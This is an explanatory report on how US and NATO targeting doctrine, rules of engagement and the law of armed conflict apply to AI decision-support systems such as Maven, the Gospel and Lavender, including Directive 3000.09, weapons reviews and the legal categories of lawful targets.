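# Targeting Doctrine and Rules of Engagement as Constraints on AI Decision Support

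## How armed forces choose targets, and where AI enters

Targeting is the work of choosing what to attack in war, ranking the choices, and matching a weapon or some other means to each. Modern armed forces do this through a staff process in which intelligence analysts, operations planners, lawyers and commanders each handle a part. The process can take from minutes to months, and much of its output is lists of targets. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the US armed forces' targeting manual, covers five types of target: facilities, individuals, equipment, organisations and virtual entities.

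The law of armed conflict, targeting doctrine and rules of engagement form three layers of rules that constrain how armed forces choose targets. Computers have helped with target selection for decades. Since about 2017, armed forces have also used machine-learning software, which finds patterns in large bodies of data, and some of it now proposes targets. Most of the rules assume that human staff propose targets, and some fit software's proposals better than others.

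### Law, doctrine and orders

The law of armed conflict is the international law that governs the conduct of war. It is also called international humanitarian law and, in US documents, the law of war. Targeting doctrine is a military's standing guidance on how its staff find, develop, check, approve, strike and assess targets. Rules of engagement are orders that set when, where, against whom and with what force a unit may act. They may be stricter than the law but not looser.

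| | Law of armed conflict | Targeting doctrine | Rules of engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | States, through treaties and settled practice | Military staffs | Political leaders and commanders |
| Whom it binds | Every party to a conflict, though a treaty binds only the states that joined it | The forces of the issuing country or alliance | The units under the order |
| Is it public? | Yes | Partly | Usually not, for a particular operation |
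| How fast it changes | Over decades | Every few years | In days, sometimes hours |

Doctrine has the least obvious standing of the three. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call their manual authoritative, but a commander may depart from it when "exceptional circumstances dictate otherwise". Departing from doctrine therefore does not in itself break the law. Some checks that may look like legal requirements, such as a board that reviews proposed targets, exist in that form only because a military chose to adopt them.

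The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, the most senior officer in the United States, is responsible for developing joint doctrine, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Development and Revision Process* (2025) sets out the procedure for revising it. The 2018 targeting manual replaced one from 2013, and a newer edition has since replaced it. Outsiders cannot easily compare the last two because current manuals are available online only to holders of a military access card, according to a chart of the series, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Pubs* (2025). The framework has survived, since the Joint Targeting School's *Joint Targeting Staff Course Syllabus* (2026), dated August, has lessons on the same phases under the same names. None of its lesson titles mentions AI or automation.

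Rules of engagement, by contrast, are specific to an operation. US forces abroad start from a standing set, and a commander can obtain or grant extra authority for a mission. The rules can also be stricter than the law. Some incidental harm to civilians is lawful, for instance, but a commander may forbid any attack that the staff expect to harm civilians. Since these orders are often secret and can change overnight, people outside the chain of command seldom know which rules applied to a given strike.

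### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

The US manual lists five principles of the law of armed conflict: military necessity, humanity, proportionality, distinction and honour. Three duties matter most in practice for anyone choosing targets.

Distinction means attacking only military targets. People who fight are lawful targets, and so are civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting. An object is a lawful target only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A school, for example, can become a military objective if enemy troops take up position there and may stop being one if they leave, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A correct label can therefore go out of date, as apparently happened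 before the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026.

Proportionality applies when civilians are near a military target. An attack is unlawful if the expected harm to them would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage" that the attacker anticipates, but the law gives no formula for comparing the two. Whether an attack is proportionate depends on what the commander could reasonably expect beforehand, not on how many civilians it actually kills.

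Precautions are the steps an attacker must take to spare civilians. Planners must check that the target is a military objective and look for weapons, timing and angles of attack that would reduce the harm. They must warn civilians before a bombardment, unless the attack depends on surprise. If it becomes apparent that the target is unlawful, the commander must cancel or suspend the attack. The duty extends to what is feasible. Software bears most directly on the law here, because feasibility depends on how much time and information people have, and software can change both.

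### The targeting cycle

US doctrine divides targeting into six phases. To see how they connect, suppose an enemy missile brigade is firing on merchant ships from a stretch of coast, and a fuel depot at the edge of a small port supplies the brigade's launch vehicles.

Phase 1 covers the commander's objectives, targeting guidance and intent. The commander wants the missile fire stopped within ten days, gives launchers priority over supplies, and decides who may validate targets on the command's behalf.

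In phase 2, target development and prioritisation, analysts study the brigade as a system of connected parts, including launchers, radars, command posts, roads and fuel. They estimate how much each part matters to the whole and how vulnerable it is. Hitting the depot would achieve little within ten days if the brigade kept a month's fuel elsewhere. In this example it keeps three days' worth, so an analyst nominates the depot for development and opens an electronic folder for the imagery, coordinates and legal notes. Once the folder meets a set standard, the depot goes onto a list of candidate targets.

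The next step, if the commander asks for it, is target vetting, a check that the intelligence is accurate, in this case that the site is a fuel depot and that the brigade uses it. Target validation is a check that striking the depot would be lawful and would fit the commander's guidance and the rules of engagement. A validated target goes on the joint target list, or on the restricted target list if some limit applies. Here the planners want to use the port's pier later, so the depot goes on the restricted list with a note to leave the pier intact. Hospitals, schools and other protected places are on a separate no-strike list, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff stress is not a target list.

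The air component then nominates the depot a second time, now for attack in a particular period, and the staff merge all such nominations into one list that ranks the depot against other targets. "Nomination" can therefore mean either proposing that analysts develop something as a target or proposing that somebody strike it soon.

Phase 3 is capabilities analysis. Specialists work out which weapons could disable the depot and what else they would damage. A row of houses stands 200 metres away, so the staff prepare a collateral damage estimate, which uses a set method to forecast the harm to nearby civilians and civilian objects. They choose a smaller bomb. Phase 4 is the commander's decision and force assignment. The commander approves, rejects or amends the ranked list, and planners assign aircraft to the approved targets.

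Phase 5 is mission planning and force execution. The squadron plans the flight, and the staff confirm that the depot is still at the location given in the folder and still worth hitting. The squadron then carries out the strike. In phase 6, combat assessment, analysts estimate the damage to the depot, how well the weapon worked and the harm to civilians, and they may recommend a second attack. Their findings inform the next round of targeting. In practice, the phases overlap.

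NATO's close equivalent, *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (AJP-3.9, 2021), subjects targeting to international law, the national laws of the countries involved, and the rules of engagement and sets of targets that the North Atlantic Council, the alliance's political decision-making body, has approved. The 2021 edition dropped its references to vetting because vetting is each nation's responsibility. The United States entered ten reservations, including one against the alliance's broad definition of a target, and it reserves the right to follow its own doctrine in coalition operations. Each headquarters could therefore apply somewhat different checks to an AI recommendation passed between allies.

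### Planned targets and targets of opportunity

The depot is an example of deliberate targeting, which deals with targets that planners know about in advance. Some are attacked at a scheduled time. Others are on call, which means the force has a plan and waits for the right moment to attack.

Dynamic targeting deals with targets that appear, or become worth striking, while operations are under way, usually within the current 24 hours. US forces handle them through six steps inside phase 5: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. Suppose that on the morning of the depot strike a drone detects a large vehicle leaving a barn. That detection is the find. To fix the vehicle, operators use other sensors to confirm what it is and exactly where. The Joint Chiefs of Staff expect positive identification at this step, meaning the required degree of certainty that the object of attack is a lawful target.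 To track the vehicle, operators keep it in view. In the target step, the staff validate the vehicle, check it against the no-strike list and the rules of engagement, estimate the harm to civilians, choose a weapon and get approval. The force then strikes, and someone makes a first assessment of the result.

The two categories describe timing, not the kind of target. A launcher that analysts listed as a target weeks ago but left off the day's plan becomes a dynamic target if it suddenly comes within reach.

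The manual applies the same general diligence to dynamic targets, though staff may describe them in less detail before the attack. If a single aircraft carries both the sensor and the weapon, its crew may find and fix a target almost at once, with a "much abbreviated coordination and approval process". Fast software is most attractive in these cases, which also leave people the least time to question its output.

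### What decision support software does

An AI decision support system is software that analyses data and offers people information, predictions or recommendations. It does not itself apply force, unlike an autonomous weapon, which, once activated, selects and attacks targets without human intervention. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, describe three uses: recognising patterns in large amounts of data, predicting scenarios, and recommending courses of action. They keep the word "support" with some reluctance, because it presumes that the software helps the human decision-maker, when in many cases it appears to weaken that person's role.

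The first function is description. A program marks the vehicle by the barn as a probable missile launcher, or joins a radar signal and a satellite image into one entry on a map. Software does this mainly in phase 2, in the find and fix steps of dynamic targeting, and in phase 6, where it can sort images of damage. Staff use prediction in phases 2 and 3 to judge how long the brigade could operate without the depot or how many people are likely to be in the houses at night. Prediction also helps with tracking, by estimating where the launcher will go next. Systems can make recommendations at almost any point after phase 1. A system may propose the depot as a target, rank it above a radar station, suggest the bomb and pick the squadron.

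None of these functions is wholly new. In an appendix on automation, the Joint Chiefs of Staff described databases that store target intelligence, models that forecast how damage to one system would spread to others, and programs that match weapons to targets. They urged commanders to automate steps of the cycle where possible, but warned against "the temptation to rely on automation for targeting expertise". The recommendations in that appendix concern the choice of weapon, while analysts search the databases and build the case for each target themselves. The older tools were also easier to check. As Nadibaidze and colleagues explain, a rule-based program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed gives the same output every time for the same input. A learning system relies on statistical patterns it finds in data, and how it gets from input to output can be hard for anyone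 to follow.

The functions also overlap. "Probable launcher" is a description, but when it appears at the top of a list that an officer has ten minutes to read, it works as a recommendation, whatever its designers call it. Dorsey and Bo (2025) make a similar legal argument in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*. They write that developers and armed forces often present such systems as mere aids, yet the systems increasingly take part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, which may narrow or even exclude human involvement in decisions that carry legal weight. Their evidence is the reported conduct of one military, Israel's, so it is better evidence that this can happen than of how often it does.

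Three systems come up often in this debate. The Maven Smart System, which the US company Palantir builds for the Pentagon, combines intelligence from many sources on one screen and helps users choose and strike targets. The other two, the Gospel and Lavender, are Israeli, and accounts of their use in Gaza since October 2023 come largely from the press. The Gospel reportedly proposes buildings and other structures as targets, and Lavender reportedly marks individuals as suspected militants.

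### Maven in the Iran war

Maven has grown from the first function into the third. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to sort through drone footage with computer vision, software that recognises objects in images. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports what it had become by the time the US air and missile campaign against Iran began on February 28, 2026. In late 2024 the Pentagon's suppliers had combined it with Claude, the AI model of the company Anthropic. Commanders could then generate lists of targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March that Maven also identified the friendly unit best placed to strike and generated courses of action, down to the munitions. After an attack it could review damage reports and produce new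 target lists within minutes. In terms of the cycle, that is some part of every phase except the first. (The government has since barred Anthropic from supplying the military, after the company refused to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and has recruited OpenAI and others in its place.)

*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) reports that the Pentagon made Maven a program of record in March 2026. This budgetary status is meant to secure long-term funding and spread the system across the armed forces.

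Figures for the war itself differ. Klare cites a White House count from April 8 that US forces had struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. The White House listed over 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 targets in Iran's industrial base, together well under half of the total. It called all 13,000 legitimate military targets, while the *New York Times* and other outlets reported the destruction of civilian facilities.

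Hudson reports 13,500 strikes and says Maven supported almost all of them. He attributes this to Reuters, linking to a March 20 report published nearly three weeks before the White House released its count. The two numbers are hard to reconcile as parts of one running total, and they may measure different things, since one target can be struck several times.

"Supported" is also a vague word. It covers both a strike on an air base that analysts had listed years earlier and Maven merely displayed on a map, and a strike on a site that nobody had considered until the software suggested it. Senior officials told reporters that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and to help choose weapons, so at least some of its work was of the second kind, but neither figure shows how much.

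## Whether the rules apply to a recommendation

The word "supported" is vague because it covers several acts that the rules treat differently. A recommendation is an output that points somebody towards a particular choice, such as striking one site before another. A target nomination formally proposes a person, object or place for a target list. A decision is a choice by someone with the authority to approve, reject or change a strike. An engagement is the attack itself, and is the only one of these acts that is a use of force.

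In the fuel depot example, software scores forty sites along the coast and ranks the depot first, which is a recommendation. An analyst agrees and submits the depot's folder for a target list, which is a nomination. Days later the commander approves a ranked list that includes the depot, which is the decision. The engagement occurs when an aircraft releases its bomb. Anyone can ignore the software's score without breaking a rule, but the staff must process the depot once the analyst has nominated it, and the squadron has a task once the commander has approved it. In dynamic targeting, all of this can take a few minutes, and one officer may accept the score and approve the strike with a single action.

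### The argument that the rules leave a gap

Rules of engagement govern people who use force, and a recommendation is not a use of force, so the rules don't govern it until somebody acts on it. If that is right, software could produce a thousand bad recommendations a day without breaching any order, and the whole burden would fall on whoever reads them. The law also appears to leave the use of AI open. CNN reported that it makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but sets no explicit limits on where they may use AI in the "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it.

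Rules of engagement bind the people who direct and approve force as well as those who use it. Target validation includes a check against them, perhaps weeks before any aircraft takes off. If the rules forbid strikes on fuel supplies, a fuel depot should fail that check, whether a person or software proposed it. A commander could also write an order about recommendations themselves, for instance that no unit may strike a target based on a software score alone, but even that order would bind only the people who read the score.

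The claim that a recommendation is not a use of force is harder to dispute. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a comparison for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), point out that a false output causes harm only if a person believes it and acts on it. But this depends on the person having a real chance to refuse. They cite experimental programmes that connect decision support to fire-control systems, so the AI can automatically cue a weapon for the user. The weapon may then be ready to fire before anyone has made a choice.

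The argument mostly holds for rules of engagement alone, but it fails for the rules as a whole because doctrine and law both apply earlier.

Doctrine regulates nominations in detail. Aftergood (2016), in *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy*, described the Chairman's *Target Development Standards*, a 230-page instruction on how to identify and approve targets correctly. It contains a warning that a lack of due diligence in target development can, in extreme cases, damage the strategic position of the United States and its allies. A candidate target proposed by a machine has to meet the same standards in this process as one proposed by an analyst. This is a good reply to the gap argument for planned targets, but a weaker one for targets of opportunity, where the process is shorter. It also does little to address how a candidate reached the analyst.

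The Pentagon approved a revised targeting doctrine in April 2026 but has not published it. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026), which relies on a Bloomberg report of internal documents, states that existing procedures assume a human operator initiates each action, while the new text envisages AI starting some steps under human supervision. If nomination is one of those steps, a machine's output could acquire formal standing before any analyst has endorsed it. A defence official told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's AI tools do not select and strike targets autonomously, which does not rule out their nominating targets.

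The legal reply rests on the duty to take precautions. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, places this duty on those who "plan or decide upon" an attack. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. The United States and Israel have not joined the protocol, though US doctrine requires planners to make the same check. Because the duty covers planning, it begins before the decision to attack. An officer who plans a day's strikes from a list of targets generated by software must therefore verify the targets on it.

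It is less clear how far back "plan" reaches. An engineer who decides, months before an attack, which patterns in phone records count as signs of a militant shapes every later list, yet has not planned any particular attack. Blanchard and Bruun observe that both autonomous weapons and decision support can move targeting choices, such as defining a target type, into design and development. The duty of precaution is hard to apply to people at that stage.

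A ranked list can also narrow the choice of targets before anyone makes a decision. Suppose that software ranks 400 buildings and the staff have time to examine only the top 20. The officer in charge may consider each of those carefully, rejecting five and approving 15, but the ranking has already excluded the other 380 without anyone deciding to exclude them. This can matter legally because Article 57 also requires an attacker who can choose between objectives offering a similar military advantage to pick the one likely to endanger civilians least, and that objective may be among the 380 buildings nobody examined.

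A recommendation can affect an attack before anyone acts on it, and even if everyone in the chain follows the rules. Dorsey and Bo have this kind of influence in mind when they criticise the assumption that decision support is benign. How much influence a recommendation has in practice depends on how readily people approve what the system recommends.

### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The main US policy on autonomy in weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It covers the design, testing, purchase and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems. Semi-autonomous systems, which include many guided missiles, attack targets that a person has selected.

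The directive's central requirement is that designers build these systems so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This design requirement does not set a minimum time for review, list what a reviewer must know, or oblige a person to approve each target. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes a 2018 government paper that called "appropriate" a flexible term, with no single level that suits every case. A ship's crew may exercise their judgment when they switch on a gun that shoots down incoming missiles, because they would have no time to approve each shot. For a planned strike on a house, one would expect somebody to consider that particular house.

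The flexibility is deliberate, and critics object to it. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the revision kept the 2012 wording and missed a chance to clarify it. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, likewise writes that the phrase has lacked a clear definition. Officials sometimes describe the directive as stricter than it is. One told the news outlet NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, 2026), but the clause on human judgment does not require this.

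As worded, the directive generally does not cover software that only advises. The 2023 text excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems". The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) did not list this exclusion, but it also applied only to weapon systems, so the addition may have been meant as a clarification. However, the directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapons that themselves find possible targets, cue them to an operator or help to prioritise them. A recommendation from a missile battery's own software can therefore fall under the directive, while the same recommendation from a program at headquarters can fall outside it.

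Maven seems to fall outside the directive, at least while it only informs people. Yet the US military uses it in every combatant command, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Congress appears to read the directive the same way. The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill would have the Pentagon extend it to mission planning. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, the analyst Bryan Clark called this a "big change", which suggests that the directive does not already cover such software.

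Standards elsewhere are broader but no more precise. The Cove, an Australian Army website, compares the American phrase with NATO's, which calls for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. NATO's wording comes from its principles for the use of AI in defence generally, so it applies whether or not a system counts as a weapon.

On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, as CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* recounts. In a letter that month, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire. His question covered targeting recommendations as well as weapons. The deadline passed in early September, but no revised text appears to have become public by early December 2026, so the 2023 version remains the latest public one.

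### How decision support differs from autonomous weapons

Blanchard and Bruun's study for SIPRI is the most direct attempt to assess whether the directive draws a sensible line. They compare the two kinds of system on characterisation, risk, law and policy, and find more differences than similarities.

| | Autonomous weapons | AI decision support |
|---|---|---|
| Place in the targeting cycle | Carrying out the mission | Most of the cycle, from drawing up target lists to assessing damage |
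| Role in a targeting decision | Carries out a general decision that people made in advance | Informs a person who makes the particular decision |
| How a false identification leads to harm | Directly, unless something stops the attack | Only if a person accepts it and acts on it |
| Main legal worry | Whether the user's assessment before activation still holds when the weapon attacks | How far a person may rely on the output when making a legal assessment |
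| Legal review as a new weapon | Clearly required | Unsettled |
| International talks | A UN expert group since 2016 | No dedicated forum as of June 2025 |

Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems need different safeguards. A commander can limit an autonomous weapon's target types, area and duration of operation in advance, and may keep a way to switch it off. These measures do little against a misleading target list, where safety depends on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard the output. Attacking faster makes this harder because it leaves less time to discover that civilians are present.

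Some problems are common to both. People remain legally responsible for the results, but investigators may struggle to establish who was at fault when many people have shaped a system and nobody can reconstruct how it produced an output. Decision support can make this worse because it enters the targeting cycle earlier. By the time of a strike, a machine-generated estimate may have passed through several documents written by people and look like ordinary intelligence.

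Blanchard and Bruun also weaken their own categories with the example of the Patriot, an American air defence system. The operator has to engage the target in manual mode, while the system engages it independently in "auto-fire" mode. Changing the mode therefore moves the same equipment from one column of the table to the other. They conclude that the category depends on configuration, rules of engagement and command as much as on the technology. This counts against the gap argument, because a commander can decide whether a battery's output remains a recommendation by ordering it to stay in manual mode.

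Decision support can also become what Blanchard and Bruun call a "de facto" autonomous weapon without anyone switching its mode, if an operator passively approves whatever appears on the screen. They cite Israel's Gospel as a system that could become one, because it reportedly keeps formal approval with a person while minimising the friction between recommendation and attack. Their evidence about Gospel comes from press accounts, and they don't specify how little scrutiny would make a system a de facto autonomous weapon. The idea is useful for judging a particular unit's practice but would be difficult to write into a regulation.

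The paper sets out three policy options without insisting on one. States could add decision support to the existing UN talks on autonomous weapons, which would draw on a decade of expertise but might cover too few systems or overload the talks. They could start a dedicated process, which could deal with the subject properly but would take time and might produce rules that conflict with those for weapons. Or they could leave decision support to general discussions of military AI, which are flexible but likely to yield only broad principles. The paper recommends that states consider whether a dedicated process is needed.

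### Whether decision support needs a weapons review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States reviews its weapons under its own policy. In *Designing Lawful Military AI*, Assaad and Dorsey (2025) say the duty to review is arguably customary law, which would bind states outside the protocol too, but they acknowledge that scholars debate this.

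According to Blanchard and Bruun, the International Committee of the Red Cross thinks that some decision support needs review. It regards software built into a weapon platform as a "means" of warfare, and software that influences how forces use weapons as part of a "method". There is also a practical reason for review, which is that it may be the only time before fielding or after that a lawyer examines the whole system, including the data it learned from and what it shows its users. Lawyers who check individual targets see its outputs one at a time and may never notice that it repeats the same mistake.

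Maven's history gives another reason for review. According to Assaad and Dorsey, operators began using the original video tool for targeting by experimenting with it, a shift the two call "intention creep". A review of the video tool would not have covered the later use, so they think a change of function should trigger a new review. They also suggest that reviews may have to be continuous, because learning systems can change after deployment.

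However, almost anything can influence how a force uses its weapons, including maps, weather forecasts and spreadsheets, and no one thinks that each of these needs a weapons review. Civilian software adapted for military work makes the boundary even harder to draw. And if the test is whether a system would be unlawful in some or all circumstances, a program that sorts information will usually pass, because somebody could use it lawfully with enough checking.

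Assaad and Dorsey concede much of this last point. They think that Lavender and the Gospel could in principle satisfy the formal criteria of an Article 36 review, and that the problem is more how a force uses such systems than how they are designed. This is a serious limitation, since a completed review could then make careless use look legitimate. A review could still help by setting conditions, such as requiring that users see the evidence behind a score or limiting the approval to a certain number of recommendations per analyst per day. Such a review seems worthwhile for software that nominates or ranks targets, but would probably be wasted effort for a general mapping tool.

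### Three test cases

In its early days, Project Maven drew boxes around vehicles in drone video. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) separates this sort of intelligence processing from target nomination, and argues that nomination is more dangerous because it lets people offload the choice of whom to attack. It adds that both kinds of system can make exactly the same mistakes. A box labelled "vehicle" recommends nothing, but a box labelled "launcher" comes close to a recommendation when the team watching the screen is looking for launchers to strike. Directive 3000.09 doesn't apply in either case if the software is separate from any weapon. The duty to verify applies in both, and it also covers vehicles without boxes, since a bus that the program missed could change the estimate of civilian harm.

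A system that ranks people is making recommendations. According to Wood and colleagues, who draw on press interviews, Lavender combines signs such as phone metadata, social media connections and frequent changes of address into a score for each person, and flags the highest scores for possible lethal action. Israel has played such software down as a glorified Excel sheet, which is a fair description of the format but leaves out the effect of the cut-off. Suppose a force treats everyone who scores above 80 as a candidate, then lowers the threshold to 70. Thousands of names may join the list without anyone having considered any of them. Whoever sets the threshold has made a targeting decision, which the rules will not cover if they apply only to the approval of individual strikes.

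The hardest case is a system that pairs a target with a weapon and waits for a person to click. Similar tools are being developed, and Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, reported on one in June. The classification depends on what the click does. If it sends a proposal to an artillery unit whose staff make their own checks, the system is still decision support. If it fires the weapon, the click is both the decision and the start of the engagement, and the software is in effect part of a weapon system. Directive 3000.09 should then apply, probably under the heading of semi-autonomous weapons, because a person still selects the target. Even if the screen looked the same, a system that fired unless somebody objected within thirty seconds would be an autonomous weapon under human supervision.

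## Who and what may be put on a target list

A force may lawfully list only people and objects that belong to a category the law allows it to attack. There is one such category for objects and three for people. A camera can often show that something is a tank, but it rarely shows what role a man has in an armed group. Most of the dispute over AI and target lists concerns people whose role is uncertain.

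### The categories in law

An object may be put on a target list only if it is a military objective, which means that it makes an effective contribution to military action and that attacking it offers a definite military advantage. Both parts of this test leave room for judgment. Vestner (2024), in *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, points out that no treaty defines "definite military advantage", though lawyers generally take it to exclude purely political gains and merely potential ones. A tank qualifies almost by its nature, but a block of flats qualifies only because of its location or its current or planned use, so an analyst has to find out what goes on inside.

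| Category of person | What puts someone in it | When an attacker may strike |
|---|---|---|
| Combatant | Belonging to a state's armed forces, except as medical or religious staff | At any time, unless wounds, sickness or surrender have taken the person out of the fight |
| Member of an armed group with a continuous combat function | A lasting role in preparing, carrying out or commanding the group's fighting | At any time, with the same exceptions, until the person gives up the role |
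| Civilian taking a direct part in hostilities | A particular hostile act | Only while the person is taking part |
| Any other civilian | Fitting none of the descriptions above | Never as the target |

Lawyers disagree most about armed groups. *A Living Document* (Maddocks, 2024) explains that domestic law settles who belongs to a state's forces, but a group like Hamas has no equivalent, so an attacker has to judge by other signs, such as the work a person does. *Direct Participation in Hostilities*, Melzer's guidance for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), treats civilians, state forces and organised armed groups as mutually exclusive categories. On this reading, someone who takes on a continuous combat function in effect becomes a combatant and forfeits civilian status (Krebsbach, 2017, *Totality of the Circumstances*). The ICRC (2008) presents the guidance as its own view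 of existing law and does not claim to change binding rules.

Under the ICRC's test, an armed group's cook or recruiter remains a civilian unless he also fights. Its bomb-maker also remains a civilian, unless he builds bombs for a specific operation or has some other combat role. The US Department of Defense's *Law of War Manual* has a wider test for who may be targeted. It includes anyone whose tasks resemble those of a state's combat, combat support or combat service support troops, which would cover the bomb-maker and perhaps the cook.

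Maddocks finds the ICRC's test too narrow, because a state's own logistics and intelligence troops are lawful targets. But she also thinks the manual's signs of membership are too loose. They include entering a safehouse that outsiders could not enter and travelling with members to remote places. The manual supports its approach with US court cases about detention at Guantanamo Bay, although the power to detain people is often broader than the power to kill them. Where a group governs territory, residents may also have little choice about using its guesthouses or roads.

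Under the ICRC's guidance, a civilian's act counts as direct participation in hostilities if it meets three conditions. The act must reach a threshold of harm, cause that harm directly, and have a "belligerent nexus", meaning roughly that the person acts in support of one side against the other. Vestner considers harm and causation observable, but the nexus depends on perceived intent. A farmer who shoots at soldiers because he thinks they are thieves is not acting in support of either side, but he may look exactly like a fighter.

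These disagreements affect how engineers label the examples used to train a model. If they label bomb-makers and cooks as members, the model will give high scores to people whose data resemble either group's. An army may have good legal reasons for choosing the wider definition, but it should make that choice before anyone assembles the data.

### Targeting by status and by conduct

Combatants and members of armed groups are targets because of their status, meaning their membership or role, so an attacker may strike them even while they sleep or drive home. Civilians who take a direct part in hostilities are targets because of their conduct, so the attacker must be able to identify an act of participation and may strike them only while they are participating.

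Rules of engagement use the same distinction. They often permit force against a person who shows "hostile intent", which Maddocks explains normally means that the person's behaviour threatens the force at that moment. Someone with the necessary authority can also declare a whole force hostile. Troops may then attack its members "as soon as they are positively identified", without waiting for a threatening act (quoted in Wolf, 2025, *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*).

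Suppose the missile brigade on the coast belongs to an armed group. Early in the campaign, the orders allow attacks only on crews who are preparing to fire. Software can help by recognising an act visible on camera, such as raising a launcher. After a week, the commander obtains a declaration that the brigade is hostile. Any member is now a target, even at home, and the staff need a way to tell members from their neighbours. Later, under political pressure, the orders narrow to the brigade's officers. This protects more people, but the staff now have to establish rank as well as membership, and a model good at finding members may be poor at telling a captain from a driver.

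These orders cannot permit more than the law does, so declaring the brigade hostile does not make the fishermen who sell it food lawful targets. But this gives the fishermen little protection if the method for finding members cannot distinguish members from people who trade with the brigade.

### From a legal class to a person at an address

Wolf divides the path from a rule to a strike into legal qualification, classification, and identification or location.

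| Stage | What people decide | What a model computes | How an error can enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal qualification | Which people, objects or classes are lawful targets | Apparently nothing, in the uses reported so far | Someone misapplies the law and includes a class of civilians |
| Classification | Which method and features to use, what score is enough, and whether to accept each result | How well each person's data match the features of the class | The features are weak, the training examples are wrong, the cut-off is too low, or the software malfunctions |
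| Identification and location | Which face, phone or address stands for the listed person, and whether to accept a match | Whether a signal at some place belongs to that person | The phone has changed hands, or the person is not at home |

Armed forces have seldom needed to separate classification from identification. A soldier who meets a man in enemy uniform has to classify him but does not need his name. A team looking for a particular commander has to identify him, but somebody has already classified him as a target. If software picks names out of a database, the force has to do both, and a mistake in either can kill a civilian. The bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during the Kosovo war was a failure of identification. The attackers mistook the embassy for another building, and nobody had classified the embassy itself as a military objective.

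AI changes classification the most, and the result depends on which features the program uses. If a man is a lawful target because he carries munitions for an armed group, a program that detects him carrying them is detecting the legally relevant fact. Wolf calls this a legally determinative feature. The usual alternative is a proxy, a feature that tends to accompany the relevant fact. A soldier is a lawful target because he belongs to the army, so his uniform is a proxy. It is an excellent one in a war where nearly all soldiers wear uniforms and nearly all civilians do not.

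Fighters who live among civilians offer no such sign, so a model combines many weak ones. In Wolf's hypothetical example, a person with all ten of a model's features has a 90 per cent probability of belonging to the class of targets. With nine features, the probability falls to 80 or 75 per cent, depending on which one is missing. Someone has to set the cut-off, and a lower one will catch more fighters but also more civilians. If the fighters in the training data come mostly from one ethnic group and the civilians from another, the model may also treat ethnicity as a sign that someone is a fighter. It will then mark civilians as fighters in any area where everyone belongs to the first group.

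Wolf argues that the duty to verify covers all these stages. Otherwise a force could study a factory carefully, conclude that it is a military objective, and then lawfully bomb a similar-looking civilian factory because its pilots flew too high to tell them apart. This is a persuasive account of the rule's purpose, but it does not settle which engineers count as planners.

When judging whether a precaution is feasible, a force may consider the time and staff it would require and the targets that would be missed. On Wolf's reading, the force must take the precaution if the benefit to civilians outweighs these drawbacks. The force can't make this comparison without knowing how often the system is wrong, so he recommends measuring its error rate first.

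### Lavender as its users described it

The fullest account of such a system in use is +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation published with the Israeli outlet Local Call. Its sources are six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who served in the Gaza war and worked directly with AI that generated targets. Fortune (2024) notes that the magazine also shared the accounts with the *Guardian*. Wolf uses the story as an illustration but warns that its factual basis is disputed.

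According to the officers, the army changed its policy before it came to rely on the software. In earlier wars, a "human target" was a senior operative whom the army could kill at home even if civilians were around. Staff cross-checked the evidence that he was senior, found his house and worked out when he was there, which they could do by hand for a few dozen people. Several officers discussed each target and a legal adviser signed off, according to the *Guardian* interviews reported in Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza*. After the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, the army reportedly made every operative in Hamas's military wing a human target, whatever his rank. The list grew to tens of thousands, many of them junior men whom Israel had not routinely tracked, and the army turned to automation to find them.

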